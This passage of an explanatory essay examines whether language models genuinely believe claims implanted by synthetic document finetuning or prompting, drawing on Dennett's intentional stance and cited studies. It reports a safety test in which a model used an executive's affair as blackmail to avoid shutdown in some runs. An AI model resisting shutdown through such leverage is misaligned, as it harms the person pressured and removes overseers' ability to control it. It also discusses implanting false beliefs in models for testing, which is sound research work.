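One reply is that if a language model acts in every context as though a claim were true, there is no further question of whether it believes the claim. This is close to interpretationism, which defines belief by how well attributing it predicts behaviour. Slocum and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* as one inspiration for belief depth.

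A good argument supports the reply. Pretending requires a difference between what someone acts on and what she believes. An actor who plays a doctor, for example, doesn't believe he is one, so he doesn't treat patients after the show. If no question, risk or instruction ever led a model to reveal a different view from the one it acted on, saying that it secretly disbelieved that view would not help us predict anything.

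If a model believes a claim, its behaviour should change with evidence about the claim, and with the stakes only as far as its credence justifies. It should not change with the name in the system prompt or with permission to stop pretending. Requiring the same behaviour in every context would be the wrong standard, because believers change their minds. For example, a model that believed a user's report that her drug was no longer on sale should give up that belief if she showed it the regulator's announcement that the drug was still available.

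By this standard, SDF claims about plausible events are the best candidates for belief in these experiments. Claims implanted by prompting don't meet the standard, because the models dropped them when told to answer sincerely. The errors attributed to Qwen also don't meet it when they appear under one name but not another. The model with the inverse cube law is harder to classify, because it seemed to have two views and used whichever the task brought out. People can be inconsistent this way too, so the model may have had a fragmented belief rather than a pretended one.

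Even SDF does more than add one belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 in the original model, 0.116 in the model trained to accept claims in its prompt, and 0.343 in models trained by SDF on a single unrelated claim. Some of what looks like a deep belief after SDF may therefore be a general tendency to treat unfamiliar things as real.

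The reply is also of limited use to safety testers, who can never try every context and often care most about rare ones. Sutradhar and Roger put a larger trained model in a scenario where it could use an executive's affair as blackmail to avoid being shut down. It did so in 13 of 120 runs with no added claim, and in 8 of 120 when the labelled part of the prompt included the claim that the situation was real. The difference is too small to show a clear effect. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed statements about its own situation, because behaviour alone could not show whether it believed them or only acted as if they were true.

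Internal differences can matter even to someone who defines belief by behaviour. If a probe separates an implanted claim from genuine knowledge, testers have a reason to look for a context in which the model would act differently. For the user's drug, they could open with "Regulators withdrew my drug", "Suppose regulators withdrew my drug" or "Let's pretend regulators withdrew my drug", then ask whether the drug is really still on sale and whether to throw the tablets away. If neither answer changed with the opening, the model's behaviour would give no sign that it distinguished what it had been told from what it had been asked to imagine.
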